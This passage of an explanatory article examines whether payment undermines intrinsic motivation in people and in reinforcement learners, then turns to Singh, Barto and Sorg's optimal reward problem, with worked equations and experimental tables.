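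Deterding and colleagues suggest starting from research on the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own movements and their effects. Neuroscientists have computational models of this feeling, but mostly for single actions, so the models don't yet distinguish Leah's guilt from her interest in the work.

Other researchers have modelled larger parts of the theory. Deterding and colleagues cite two examples from 2019. Ferreira Chame and colleagues modelled how a person's motivation in a particular situation interacts with their general motivation, and Zhang and colleagues modelled how intrinsic goals can turn into extrinsic ones. Such models could eventually show how autonomy and competence affect each other over time, which is hard to work out from verbal descriptions.

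### Other people

Relatedness has received even less attention. None of the formulas for competence includes another agent, except as one more thing that might change or surprise the learning agent. Deterding and colleagues write that researchers working on competence-based rewards are only beginning to study social motives.

One approach extends empowerment to a partner, so that an agent tries to protect the partner's options as well as its own. A computer-controlled companion in a game might then avoid blocking a doorway that the player needs. This could produce helpful behaviour without a designer listing every way to help. But relatedness also includes wanting others to care about oneself, and the companion would act the same way if the player ignored it.

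The needs may also affect one another. After the online game added the computer opponents, the University of Florida researchers found that players won more and team play increased by 28%. They think winning made players more confident about joining their friends. If so, a model of competence would need to account for friends to predict how people play, even though Deci and Ryan treat relatedness as only a background condition for intrinsic motivation.

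Psychologists have proposed a fourth need, for novelty and variety, because people's answers to questionnaires about it are statistically distinct from their answers about competence. Deterding and colleagues point out that the engineering results give a reason for caution. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot was rewarded only for learning progress, yet it also sought out new situations, so a single mechanism can produce both kinds of behaviour. Two distinct sets of answers are therefore not enough to establish two needs, although the robot doesn't show that people have only one such mechanism.

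## Does payment weaken intrinsic motivation, and would it do so in a reinforcement learner?

Until about 1970, most psychologists who studied rewards expected pay to add to a person's existing interest in an activity. Richard deCharms suspected that it could reduce that interest, because people who act for a reward may stop feeling that the action begins with them. Harlow's experiments with monkeys had already produced some early evidence of this. According to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, monkeys rewarded for playing with the puzzles explored them less spontaneously than unrewarded monkeys.

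Edward Deci tested whether payment weakens intrinsic motivation in people for his doctoral dissertation and published the results in 1971. If pay and interest add up, people should go back to doing an activity as much as they did before they were paid once the pay stops. Deci predicted that they would do it less, a drop now known as the undermining effect.

### Deci's puzzles and headlines

The puzzle experiment had only 24 participants, all university students. They came for three sessions on separate days and worked with Soma, a set of three-dimensional pieces that fit together into various shapes. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session, one group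 earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told this group that the money had run out. The other group never heard about money.

The paid group spent much less time on the puzzles in the last break than in the first. Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* reports that the paid group's change between those breaks was 77.6 seconds lower than the unpaid group's, or about a sixth of a break.

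Richard Ryan has worked with Deci for decades, but he and his colleagues openly acknowledge this study's weaknesses. The result was only marginally significant, and the groups already differed in the first session. The break in the middle of the experiment may also not have felt like free time, since participants might have used it to practise for the next puzzles. Ryan and his colleagues think a journal would very likely reject the paper today.

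In Deci's next experiment, two teams of four wrote headlines for a student newspaper. One team received 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. Deci treated speed as a sign of interest, which is debatable, and the sample of eight people was very small. In a third experiment, he repeated the puzzle study with praise instead of money. Students who received praise stayed interested, while the others became less interested.

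In 1972 Deci published studies with a simpler design, in which he randomly assigned people to groups, ran a single session and measured how they used their free time at the end. Paying people for each solved puzzle again reduced the time they spent on puzzles afterwards, but paying them just to turn up did not, so payment alone could not explain the effect.

### Prizes that children did not expect

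Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett extended this work to preschool children and drawing materials in 1973. They chose the half of the children who had shown the most interest in the materials, as *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes. They promised some of these children a "Good Player" award for drawing, gave others the same award as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. Later, when the materials were available in the classroom with no award on offer, the children who had been promised the award spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with about 18% for those who had received it as a surprise and 17% for those who had received nothing.

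The surprised children had also won a prize and got none for drawing later, yet they kept their interest. The groups differed in whether the children knew about the prize while they were drawing. Any explanation of undermining, in people or machines, has to account for this difference.

### How large is the effect?

Other researchers soon found undermining with different tasks, rewards and ages, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the existing experiments and concluded that the effect was minimal and largely irrelevant to education policy. Two years later Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called the effect a myth. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with a meta-analysis of 128 experiments. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. Ryan and colleagues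 say their side found wrong numbers and misclassified studies in the critics' work.

Meta-analyses usually express such effects as $d$, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. In the 1999 analysis, rewards for taking part in an interesting activity reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.36 for rewards for finishing and 0.28 for rewards for doing well. Tangible rewards reduced children's interest more than college students'.

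In a further meta-analysis in 2001, Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce still denied that rewards have a general negative effect. But they too found that tangible rewards that were promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people did could reduce interest in an enjoyable activity. By then the two sides disagreed mostly about rewards for good performance.

*When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) re-examines the question using 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The table gives the average effects after the rewards ended.

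| Reward | Free time spent on the activity ($d$) | Reported interest ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| For finishing | −0.48 | No significant effect |
| For doing well | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| Unexpected | No significant effect (−0.04) | No significant effect |
| Not tied to the task | No significant effect (+0.10) | No significant effect |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.26 |

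Across all expected rewards, the effect on free time spent on the activity was −0.41. If these times follow a bell curve, the average person who had expected a reward spent less time on the activity than about 66% of unrewarded people. The effect is modest and may in fact be smaller, because Lehtivuori used only published articles and journals tend to favour positive results. The pattern fits Deci and Ryan's distinction between information and control fairly well. People rewarded for doing well also learn that they are competent, which could offset some of the harm.

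The gap between the two columns is harder to explain. People who had worked for a reward went back to the activity less, but most did not say they found it less interesting. Perhaps some of them regarded the activity as a job they had finished. If so, free time would measure both whether people think they have a reason to continue and how much they enjoy the activity.

The effect is also much less clear outside the laboratory. Lehtivuori combined 42 samples of employees and found practically no correlation (0.05) between performance pay and intrinsic motivation at work. The correlation was −0.10 where employees saw the pay as more controlling than informative. These studies can't establish whether the pay affected motivation, since managers may offer bonuses mainly for certain kinds of job.

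Most of the laboratory experiments used simple, enjoyable tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with children, so they do not show whether paying people for dull tasks does any harm. The results also may not hold for everyone. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect did not differ from zero.

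The undermining of intrinsic motivation is also compatible with evidence that pay improves performance while it lasts. In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined forty years of research and found that incentives and intrinsic motivation both predicted performance. Incentives were more closely linked to the quantity of work, and intrinsic motivation to its quality. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when an incentive depended directly on performance. A bonus scheme could therefore increase how much work employees do while it runs, yet leave them less willing to do it for its own sake after it ends.

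### A stopwatch in a brain scanner

In 2010 Kou Murayama and three colleagues looked for undermining in the brain. Their participants lay in a scanner and played a game that most people enjoy, pressing a button at the right moment on a virtual stopwatch. Half knew they would earn money for each success. The other half received a comparable sum as a surprise at the end. In a second session, everyone knew there was no money to earn. After each session, the participants had free time outside the scanner, when they could keep playing.

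The group that had played for money played less in their free time. While the money was on offer, they had shown more activity than the other group in the striatum and midbrain, parts of the brain's reward network, but in the second session they showed less. Both groups had responded more to success than to failure throughout the first session, so winning was rewarding even without money. People whose activity in these areas was lower in the second session also tended to play less afterwards.

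A 2014 study with 64 participants, *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, supports only part of this. Money again raised activity in the reward network while it was on offer, but activity did not fall after the money stopped, so the drop that Murayama's team observed is not a settled finding. Praise, by contrast, was followed by a stronger response to success.

These studies suggest that pay and interest rely on some of the same brain mechanisms. *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* cites Kim's argument that both engage the same dopamine circuits, which combine factors such as the size of a reward and the effort it takes. If so, engineers may have reason to combine pay and interest in a single number too, but the way they do it is a problem.

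### Adding pay to curiosity

When a reinforcement learning agent has both a task and an intrinsic reward, the usual rule is to add them:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. The agent may never find the task reward if $\beta$ is too low, and may neglect the task to look for new things if it is too high. Designers usually choose $\beta$ by trial and error. Many bonuses also shrink with experience, so the task reward eventually influences the agent's behavior more than the bonus does.

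Researchers also use the rule to model people. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), agents receive a reward from the environment and a smaller social reward that depends on how their contribution to a public good compares with other players'. The paper calls the social reward intrinsic, although Deci and Ryan would be unlikely to apply that word to concern for reputation. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, a learner weighs the outcome together with a yes-or-no signal of whether it reached a goal. This model explained the choices of 935 people in three earlier data sets about as well as the main alternative. Adding rewards can therefore describe some human learning well, but these experiments did not test what happens when pay is withdrawn.

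For that, we can work out the prediction. If an agent's behaviour stays the same, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

$$V = V_{\text{task}} + \beta\, V_{\text{int}}$$

Removing the task reward eliminates $V_{\text{task}}$ but leaves the intrinsic value term unchanged. Burda and colleagues' agent for *Montezuma's Revenge* learned the two values separately and then added them.

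As an illustration, suppose an agent can solve puzzles, and each puzzle gives an intrinsic reward of 1 that doesn't wear off. Ignoring later consequences, the Q-learning update reduces to

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5 and no pay, the value of a puzzle settles at 1. A designer then adds pay of 2 per puzzle, so each puzzle gives a reward of 3. The value rises to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, and approaches 3. Once it has practically reached 3, the pay stops. The value falls to 2 after one unpaid puzzle, then to 1.5 and 1.25, and after $n$ unpaid puzzles it is

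$$Q_n = 1 + 2 \times 0.5^{\,n}.$$

For any learning rate between 0 and 1 and any amount of pay, the last term shrinks but never becomes negative, so the value never drops below its starting point. Skinner's followers expected the same return to baseline in people.

During a short break, the agent would show the opposite of undermining. Suppose it can also read magazines, which are worth 1.2. An agent that was never paid goes straight to the magazines, while the formerly paid agent keeps solving puzzles until their value falls below 1.2, which takes four unpaid puzzles. An observer who timed how long each agent spent on the puzzles would conclude that pay had increased the agent's interest in them.

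### Boredom that looks like undermining

The result changes if the intrinsic reward shrinks with practice. An agent with the count bonus receives $1/\sqrt{N}$ for its $N$th visit to an activity. Pay might lead it to visit the activity 100 times, while an unpaid agent visits 25 times. When the pay ends and its effect on the values has worn off, the paid agent's bonus is 0.1 and the unpaid agent's is 0.2. If reading magazines is worth 0.15, the unpaid agent will continue the activity and the paid agent will read instead.

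The paid agent's bonus is smaller only because it has had more practice, though the result resembles undermining. If the unpaid agent had also made 100 visits, its bonus would be 0.1 too. These numbers are only an illustration, but the same thing would happen with any reward that fades as the agent learns, including learning progress.

Similar boredom with drawing can't explain the difference between the expected and the unexpected award, because the children in both groups drew under the same conditions before any of them received a prize. For a count bonus to fall by half, the children who expected an award would have needed to draw four times as many pictures. Murayama's team likewise had both groups play the stopwatch game in the scanner, and still found a difference afterwards. Boredom might still contribute to undermining in everyday life, where people who get paid for something often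 do far more of it.

An additive agent should also respond differently from people to the unexpected award. If the reward is large enough to affect learning at all, the agent will tend to credit it to whatever came before, so the award should make drawing more valuable to it. In people, unexpected rewards make practically no difference to intrinsic motivation.

### What would a model need?

One possible addition is a contrast with past pay. Unpaid work may feel worse to someone who has just earned money for it than to someone who never did. To model this, we can subtract from each reward a fraction of the amount by which it falls short of recent rewards:

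$$u = r + k\,(r - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar r$ is a running average of the rewards for that activity, and $u$ replaces $r$ in the update. Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and the average adjusts at the same rate as the value. When the pay of 2 stops, the average is still 3, so $u$ for the first unpaid puzzle is $1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 3) = 0$. The value then falls below 1 for a while and recovers as the average falls toward 1.

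Contrast with earlier pay can't be the whole explanation, because surveillance and deadlines also reduce intrinsic motivation without paying anyone. Contrast also doesn't easily explain why surprise awards leave intrinsic motivation intact, unless the average includes only the rewards that a person expected.

Deci and Ryan's theory suggests instead multiplying the intrinsic reward by an autonomy score, here $1 - c$, where $c$ is how controlled the agent feels:

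$$r = r_{\text{task}} + (1 - c)\, r_{\text{int}}$$

If promised pay raises $c$ to 0.5, a puzzle is worth 2.5 while the pay lasts. If the feeling of control persists after the pay stops, the value approaches 0.5, half its original level. The table compares this rule with the other two, using the same puzzle and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Unpaid puzzles since the pay stopped | Simple sum | Contrast with past pay | Feeling of control |
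|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Eventually | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The control rule can also explain the effects of deadlines and surprise awards, if a deadline raises $c$ and a surprise doesn't. But without a formula for autonomy, the designer has to set $c$ by hand in each case. Researchers could still test the control rule against the contrast rule by giving people plenty of unpaid practice after the pay ends. Their interest should recover if contrast alone had reduced it.

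### Inferring one's own motives

Lepper and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, overjustification. People judge their own interests partly by watching what they do. A child who draws after being promised a prize may conclude that she drew for the prize.

Bayes' rule shows how this separates the two kinds of award. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that she likes drawing and that she doesn't. With no prize on offer, she would draw on 90% of occasions if she liked it and on 20% if she didn't. When she finds herself drawing, the probability that she likes it rises to

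$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

With a prize on offer, she would draw 90% of the time either way, so she learns nothing from drawing and the probability stays at 0.5. A surprise prize can't have been her reason for drawing, so she again arrives at 0.82.

This explains a difference between the groups, but the confidence of the child who expects a prize merely stays the same. Her interest would fall below its starting level only if the offer itself were evidence against the activity. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a model of this kind in 2003, in which a reward can reveal that the person offering it thinks the task is unattractive. For example, suppose a child is 80% sure that an activity is fun, and knows that adults promise prizes for 20% of fun activities and 60% of dull ones. After an adult promises her a prize, she should be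 only about 57% sure that the activity is fun.

There are two reasons to doubt that self-inference explains most of the effect. If it did, a more effective reward should undermine interest more, because it would be a more convincing reason for having acted. The review *reinforcement behaviour constraint and overjustification effect* finds that the evidence points the other way. Self-reported interest should also fall at least as much as the free time people spend on the activity, since the inference is about interest. In Lehtivuori's figures, it falls much less.

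Undermining also occurs in children who are probably too young for this sort of reasoning. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello with toddlers about 20 months old. When an adult dropped something or couldn't reach it, the toddlers tried to help nearly 90% of the time. Some then received a cube for operating a jingling toy each time they helped, some received thanks, and others got no response. Later, when no reward was offered, the toddlers who had received cubes helped less than either of the other groups. Toddlers that age might still be capable of a very simple form of self-inference, but they seem unlikely to weigh up why adults offer prizes.

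### Undermining as a change of learning system

Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, produced a drop below the unpaid level without any reasoning about motives. They started from existing models in which the brain has two ways to choose an action. A goal-directed system learns which action leads where and searches ahead for the best plan. A habitual system stores only how rewarding each action has been, which is quicker but less flexible.

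They then gave the goal-directed system an intrinsic reward for learning progress, measured by how much its model of the environment changes. The habitual system has no such model, so it gets no intrinsic reward. If pay shifts the agent towards habit, the agent also loses its intrinsic reward.

In the model, the agent plans ahead only if

$$\text{VPI} > \bar R\,\tau.$$

VPI, the value of perfect information, estimates how much the agent would gain by finding out what its actions are really worth. The agent compares this with $\tau \bar R$, the reward it misses while thinking, where $\tau$ is the time it takes to think and $\bar R$ is its average reward. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and VPI is 0.05. An agent with an average reward of 0.2 should plan, because it misses only 0.02 by thinking. At an average of 0.8 it would miss 0.08, so it will act out of habit. The model also gives each action a penalty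 to represent effort. Once payment ends, an agent that relies on habit has only this penalty to learn from, and no curiosity to offset it.

Boedecker and colleagues report that the simulated agents were less active after external reward stopped than agents that had never received any. The agents also did worse on complex problems when the promised reward was higher, as people sometimes do. The researchers tested this on tasks that need a long chain of steps with no visible progress on the way, so the result is more relevant to puzzles than to drawing.

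The model's account of habit complicates the prediction for simple tasks, because habit can prolong an activity as well as cut it short. In simulations of rats pressing a lever for food, the agent kept pressing after long training even when the food had lost its value. The threshold also depends on average reward, whatever the reward was for. If that average includes money for merely turning up, the money should push the agent towards habit too, but in Deci's 1972 studies and Lehtivuori's analysis, such payment did not weaken intrinsic motivation. The model shows that a reinforcement learner could have something like undermining, but not necessarily for the same reason as people.

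### Tests on language-model agents

Agents built from language models give researchers another way to study self-inference. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) tested such agents in a version of a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. In the original experiment, people did a very boring task and then received either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that it was fun. Those who got one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got twenty, supposedly because one dollar was too little to justify the lie.

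The artificial agents hardly responded to the money. Some didn't mention it in their written reasoning and only complained that the task was boring, so their ratings did not differ between the two sums. Adding a module for self-awareness improved the results significantly, which fits the idea that a model of these effects needs some way to represent its own motives. However, the experiment appears in many textbooks, so a language model may have learned how participants are supposed to react. The experiment also uses a dull task, whereas a task must be interesting for payment to undermine intrinsic motivation.

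A closer test would train reinforcement learners on an activity that already earns them an intrinsic reward. Some would also receive an extrinsic reward for each attempt, some would receive the same total in one unpredictable reward at the end, and some would receive no extrinsic reward. All would make the same number of attempts, to rule out satiation, and would then choose between the activity and an alternative of similar value.

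Even then, an agent that uses a neural network might drop below baseline simply because training on the extrinsic reward changed the network that also controls its curious behaviour and overwrote some of that behaviour. To check, researchers could keep the reward and the amount of training the same and vary only whether the agent's observations indicate, while it acts, that the reward depends on its actions. A difference between agents with and without that information would be much closer to what Lepper and his colleagues found in children.

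## Are intrinsic rewards stand-ins for evolutionary success?

If monkeys like Harlow's find puzzles rewarding without having to learn to, it is presumably because this trait helped their ancestors survive and breed. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into an optimization problem. They simulated simple creatures, gave them thousands of different reward functions, and recorded which ones made the creatures most successful. The best functions gave reward for some things that brought no success by themselves, such as drinking water and opening boxes.

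### A search inside a search

The problem has four parts. The agent $A$ is a learning algorithm that is complete except for a reward function. The reward space $\mathcal{R}_A$ contains every reward function that this agent could have. The probability distribution $P$ gives the agent's chance of being born into each possible environment. The fitness function $F$ takes the complete history $h$ of the agent's lifetime and returns a number, such as how many children the agent had. The agent learns from its rewards and never receives the value of $F$.

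The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $\langle A(r_A), E\rangle$ stands for the agent living in environment $E$ and learning from the reward function $r_A$. The inner average is over chance events within a life, and the outer average is over the environments the agent might be born into. For example, suppose half of all agents are born in a wet valley and half in a dry one. One reward function leads to 10 children in the wet valley and none in the dry one, and another leads to 6 in either. The averages are 5 and 6, so the second reward function is better, although it does worse in the wet valley.

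To estimate the average fitness under one reward function, a program picks an environment at random, gives the agent a fresh table of values, lets it live and learn, and records its fitness. It repeats this for many lives before moving on to the next reward function. Evolution, or a program imitating it, therefore searches for a good reward function over many lives, while the agent searches within each life for good behaviour under the reward function it was born with.

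Singh and his co-authors expected the two searches to capture different facts. A reward function has to work wherever the agent is born, so it can reflect only what all the environments have in common, such as that food comes in boxes. The agent has to learn for itself where the boxes are. In Hull's terms, evolution supplies the primary rewards and the agent works out the secondary ones.

The search always includes the fitness-based reward function, which rewards only what counts as fitness, for example by giving 1 for each child. By definition, then, the optimal reward function can never do worse than this one. The experiments were needed to find out whether any other reward function does better, and what it rewards.

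### A penalty for thirst

The first creature lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water. These corners vary between environments but stay the same throughout the creature's life of 75,000 steps. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking stops its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. Drinking doesn't add to fitness directly, but the creature cannot eat while thirsty.

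A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry creature loses an extra 0.04 for each step on which it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a penalty like this, and fitness peaked at 0.04. With much larger penalties, creatures avoided thirst but ate too rarely. The two numbers in the bottom row seem to reward thirst, which is odd, but they hardly ever apply because creatures are hungry nearly all the time.

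A creature with a fitness-based reward could in principle learn on its own that water is useful. The value of eating would spread back to drinking, as the door's value spread back through the corridor in the Q-learning example. The penalty gives the creature a reason to drink before it has learned that connection.

The exact reward values matter even when two reward functions rank outcomes the same way. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry worked very badly. Making the reward for hunger slightly negative worked much better, presumably because it makes the creature try things. The values in its table all start close to zero, so if its learning rate is 0.1 and the reward for hunger is −0.05, the value of an action that leaves it hungry drops to about −0.005 after one attempt, and an action it has never tried now looks better.

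### Opening boxes before there is any food

In a second experiment, the same grid contains two boxes, placed in any two of the four corners. A closed box holds food. When the creature opens a box, the box is half-open for one step, and if the creature doesn't eat the food in that step, the food is lost. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and then it holds food again. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

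The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and the state of the two boxes but not on the creature's location. They ran the experiment in two versions. In the first, the creature lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the second, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so it could not gain any fitness during that half. The researchers meant this period as an extreme form of childhood. The table gives the best reward function for each version, from the fuller 2010 report by Singh and colleagues.

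| State of the creature and boxes | Food throughout life | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
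| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food was always available, the best reward function gave a hungry creature a positive reward for opening a box. When food came late, the reward for opening a box was -0.01, while the reward in every other hungry state was -0.05. That difference of 0.04 is enough to favor opening a box, because the creature only compares its options.

The late-food version shows the purpose of such a reward most clearly. The best fitness-based reward function gives −0.01 for every hungry state, so until food appears, nothing the creature does changes its reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, every value in its table drifts toward $-0.01/(1-0.99) = -1$, and the creature learns nothing useful about boxes until food arrives. By then, the creature with the best reward function overall has spent 10,000 steps running between the boxes and opening them. It already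 knows the way, so its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate as soon as there is food.

A creature with the best reward function also keeps using both boxes. Walking between them takes fewer than 10 steps on average, while an open box takes about 10 to close, so a creature that alternates eats more than one that waits for one box to close. Creatures with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box. Creatures with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. The best reward function had to balance playing with the boxes against eating from them.

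### A bird that cannot see the worm

The third experiment, which appears only in the 2010 report, uses a different learner. A bird lives in three parallel corridors of three squares each, connected at one end. A worm sits at the closed end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the closed end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when both are on the same square.

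This bird plans by counting how often each action has led from one situation to another, using the counts to predict what will happen next, and choosing the action with the best predicted future. However, it plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant. It keeps no record of which corridors it has checked since its last meal, so it can't work out where the worm must be.

The reward is a weighted sum of two parts:

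$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

The first part, $\phi_F$, is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. In the second part, $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. An action it last took one step ago earns a bonus of 0, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. Unlike a count bonus, this bonus rises again when the bird goes a while without taking the action in that situation. The table shows how many worms the birds ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 simulated lives.

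| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating alone | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Its model keeps predicting food where it has eaten before, so it waits there. The next worm always appears somewhere else. With the best reward function, the bird's model makes the same mistake, but a large bonus for actions the bird hasn't taken recently keeps it moving through the corridors. It still needs a smaller reward for eating, because otherwise it would have no particular reason to eat a worm when it found one.

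### Why it can be a mistake to pursue fitness directly

A creature can have more evolutionary success by wanting something other than that success. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) explains this apparent paradox by the creature's limitations. An agent with no limits would always act in whatever way brings the highest expected fitness, given what it has observed, so rewarding it for anything else could not improve its results. A stand-in can help only if an agent falls short of this ideal, for example because it cannot remember enough, look far enough ahead or live long enough to learn.

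They tested this by varying how many steps ahead the bird could plan, from zero to nine, and searching for the best reward function at each depth. In this version the bird could see the worm, and it never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to find a route to food. A bird that couldn't plan at all acted at random whatever its reward, so no reward function helped. A bird that could plan eight steps or more behaved perfectly with a reward only for eating. Between these extremes, the bonus for actions not taken recently helped a great deal, and in some cases it improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

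Sorg and colleagues also compared the bird that cannot see the worm with an ideal bird that keeps track of which corridors it has checked. Over long runs, the ideal bird ate a worm about every 9 steps, the bird with the bonus about every 13, and a bird acting at random about every 167. The bonus therefore makes up for much of the missing memory.

Sometimes the best stand-in mainly penalises the agent for errors in its own model, rather than rewarding curiosity. In another of their experiments, a dark room lies on the short route between two feeding places, and the agent can't tell the two squares inside it apart. With a reward for eating alone, the agent keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes emerge on the other. The best reward function weighted eating at 0.267 and errors in the agent's model at −0.963. It also included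 a small bonus for rarely tried actions, so that the agent would build a model in the first place. The agent then learned to walk round the dark room and ate more than six times as often, within 1% of the best that an agent avoiding the room could do.

This is nearly the reverse of Schmidhuber's first proposal, which rewarded the agent for prediction errors. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, compares the penalty to anxiety. Prediction errors are worth seeking if the agent can learn from them, and worth avoiding if it can't. Nearly the same weights also worked in a second world, which had a strong wind instead of the dark room, so the penalty's benefit was not specific to one map.

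Sorg goes further and shows that the best reward function can reverse the preferences of the designer, who stands in for evolution in these experiments. An agent lives on a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values eating a worm at 0.04 and eating a fish at 1. But to catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn.

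An agent that lives for 12,000 to 25,000 steps has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward function for such an agent makes worms very rewarding and fish very unpleasant. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function makes fish rewarding and worms unpleasant, so that the agent won't eat its bait. Agents that pursued the designer's own values did well by fishing only if they lived for at least 40,000 steps. The more often an agent acts at random, the more often it eats its bait by accident, and the longer it has to live to benefit from finding fish rewarding.

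So the same fitness function can produce opposite preferences in creatures that differ only in lifespan or clumsiness, and nobody could use it alone to work out what a creature should enjoy.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people in 2006. Singh and colleagues quote their argument that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible. Nobody has this understanding, so people do better if they also want food and sex. Samuelson and Swinkels apply the same reasoning to fears. Many people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. As Sorg retells it, people are not perfect at telling snakes apart, and testing their judgment by experience can kill them. A general fear of snakes makes up for this.

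### Bonuses that an agent learns away

Engineers had another way of adding helpful rewards, called shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and gave it a small bonus for riding in the right direction. When they didn't penalise riding away from the goal, the cyclist rode in circles and collected the bonus on every lap.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general cure in 1999. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

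$$b = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Apart from a small effect of discounting, a full circle now brings nothing, because what the cyclist gains on the way toward the goal it loses on the way back. More exactly, when we add up the discounted bonuses over a long life, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

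Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions can't change that. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. It can still speed up learning by giving the agent earlier feedback.

Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that for a large class of learners, including Q-learning, such a bonus has exactly the same effect as starting the table of values at numbers other than zero. Experience gradually overwrites those starting values, so shaping rewards can be "learned away", as Niekum (2010) writes in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*.

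This makes shaping safe but too weak for the creatures above. A shaping bonus for opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food before it became useful. The bird in the corridors needs a permanent change, because the best plan under its faulty model leaves it stuck. Singh and colleagues add that shaping is a poor match for what psychologists call intrinsic motivation, since animals' interest in new things lasts as long as their interest in food.

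Ng and his co-authors' guarantee about shaping also doesn't account for the learner's limits. It concerns the best possible policy, which a limited agent may never find. If the creatures in the boxes experiment could live long enough in a stable world, a reward of 1 for a meal and 0 otherwise would eventually lead them to the best behaviour too. In practice they die before then, and their success is measured by how much they ate during their lives.

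Without the guarantee, designing rewards by guesswork is risky. The standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto tells designers to use rewards to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Barto and his co-authors still consider this good advice for a designer who is guessing. Their own reward functions do contain knowledge about how to succeed, but they had to search thousands of candidates to find versions that worked.

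### Is the difference only a matter of distance?

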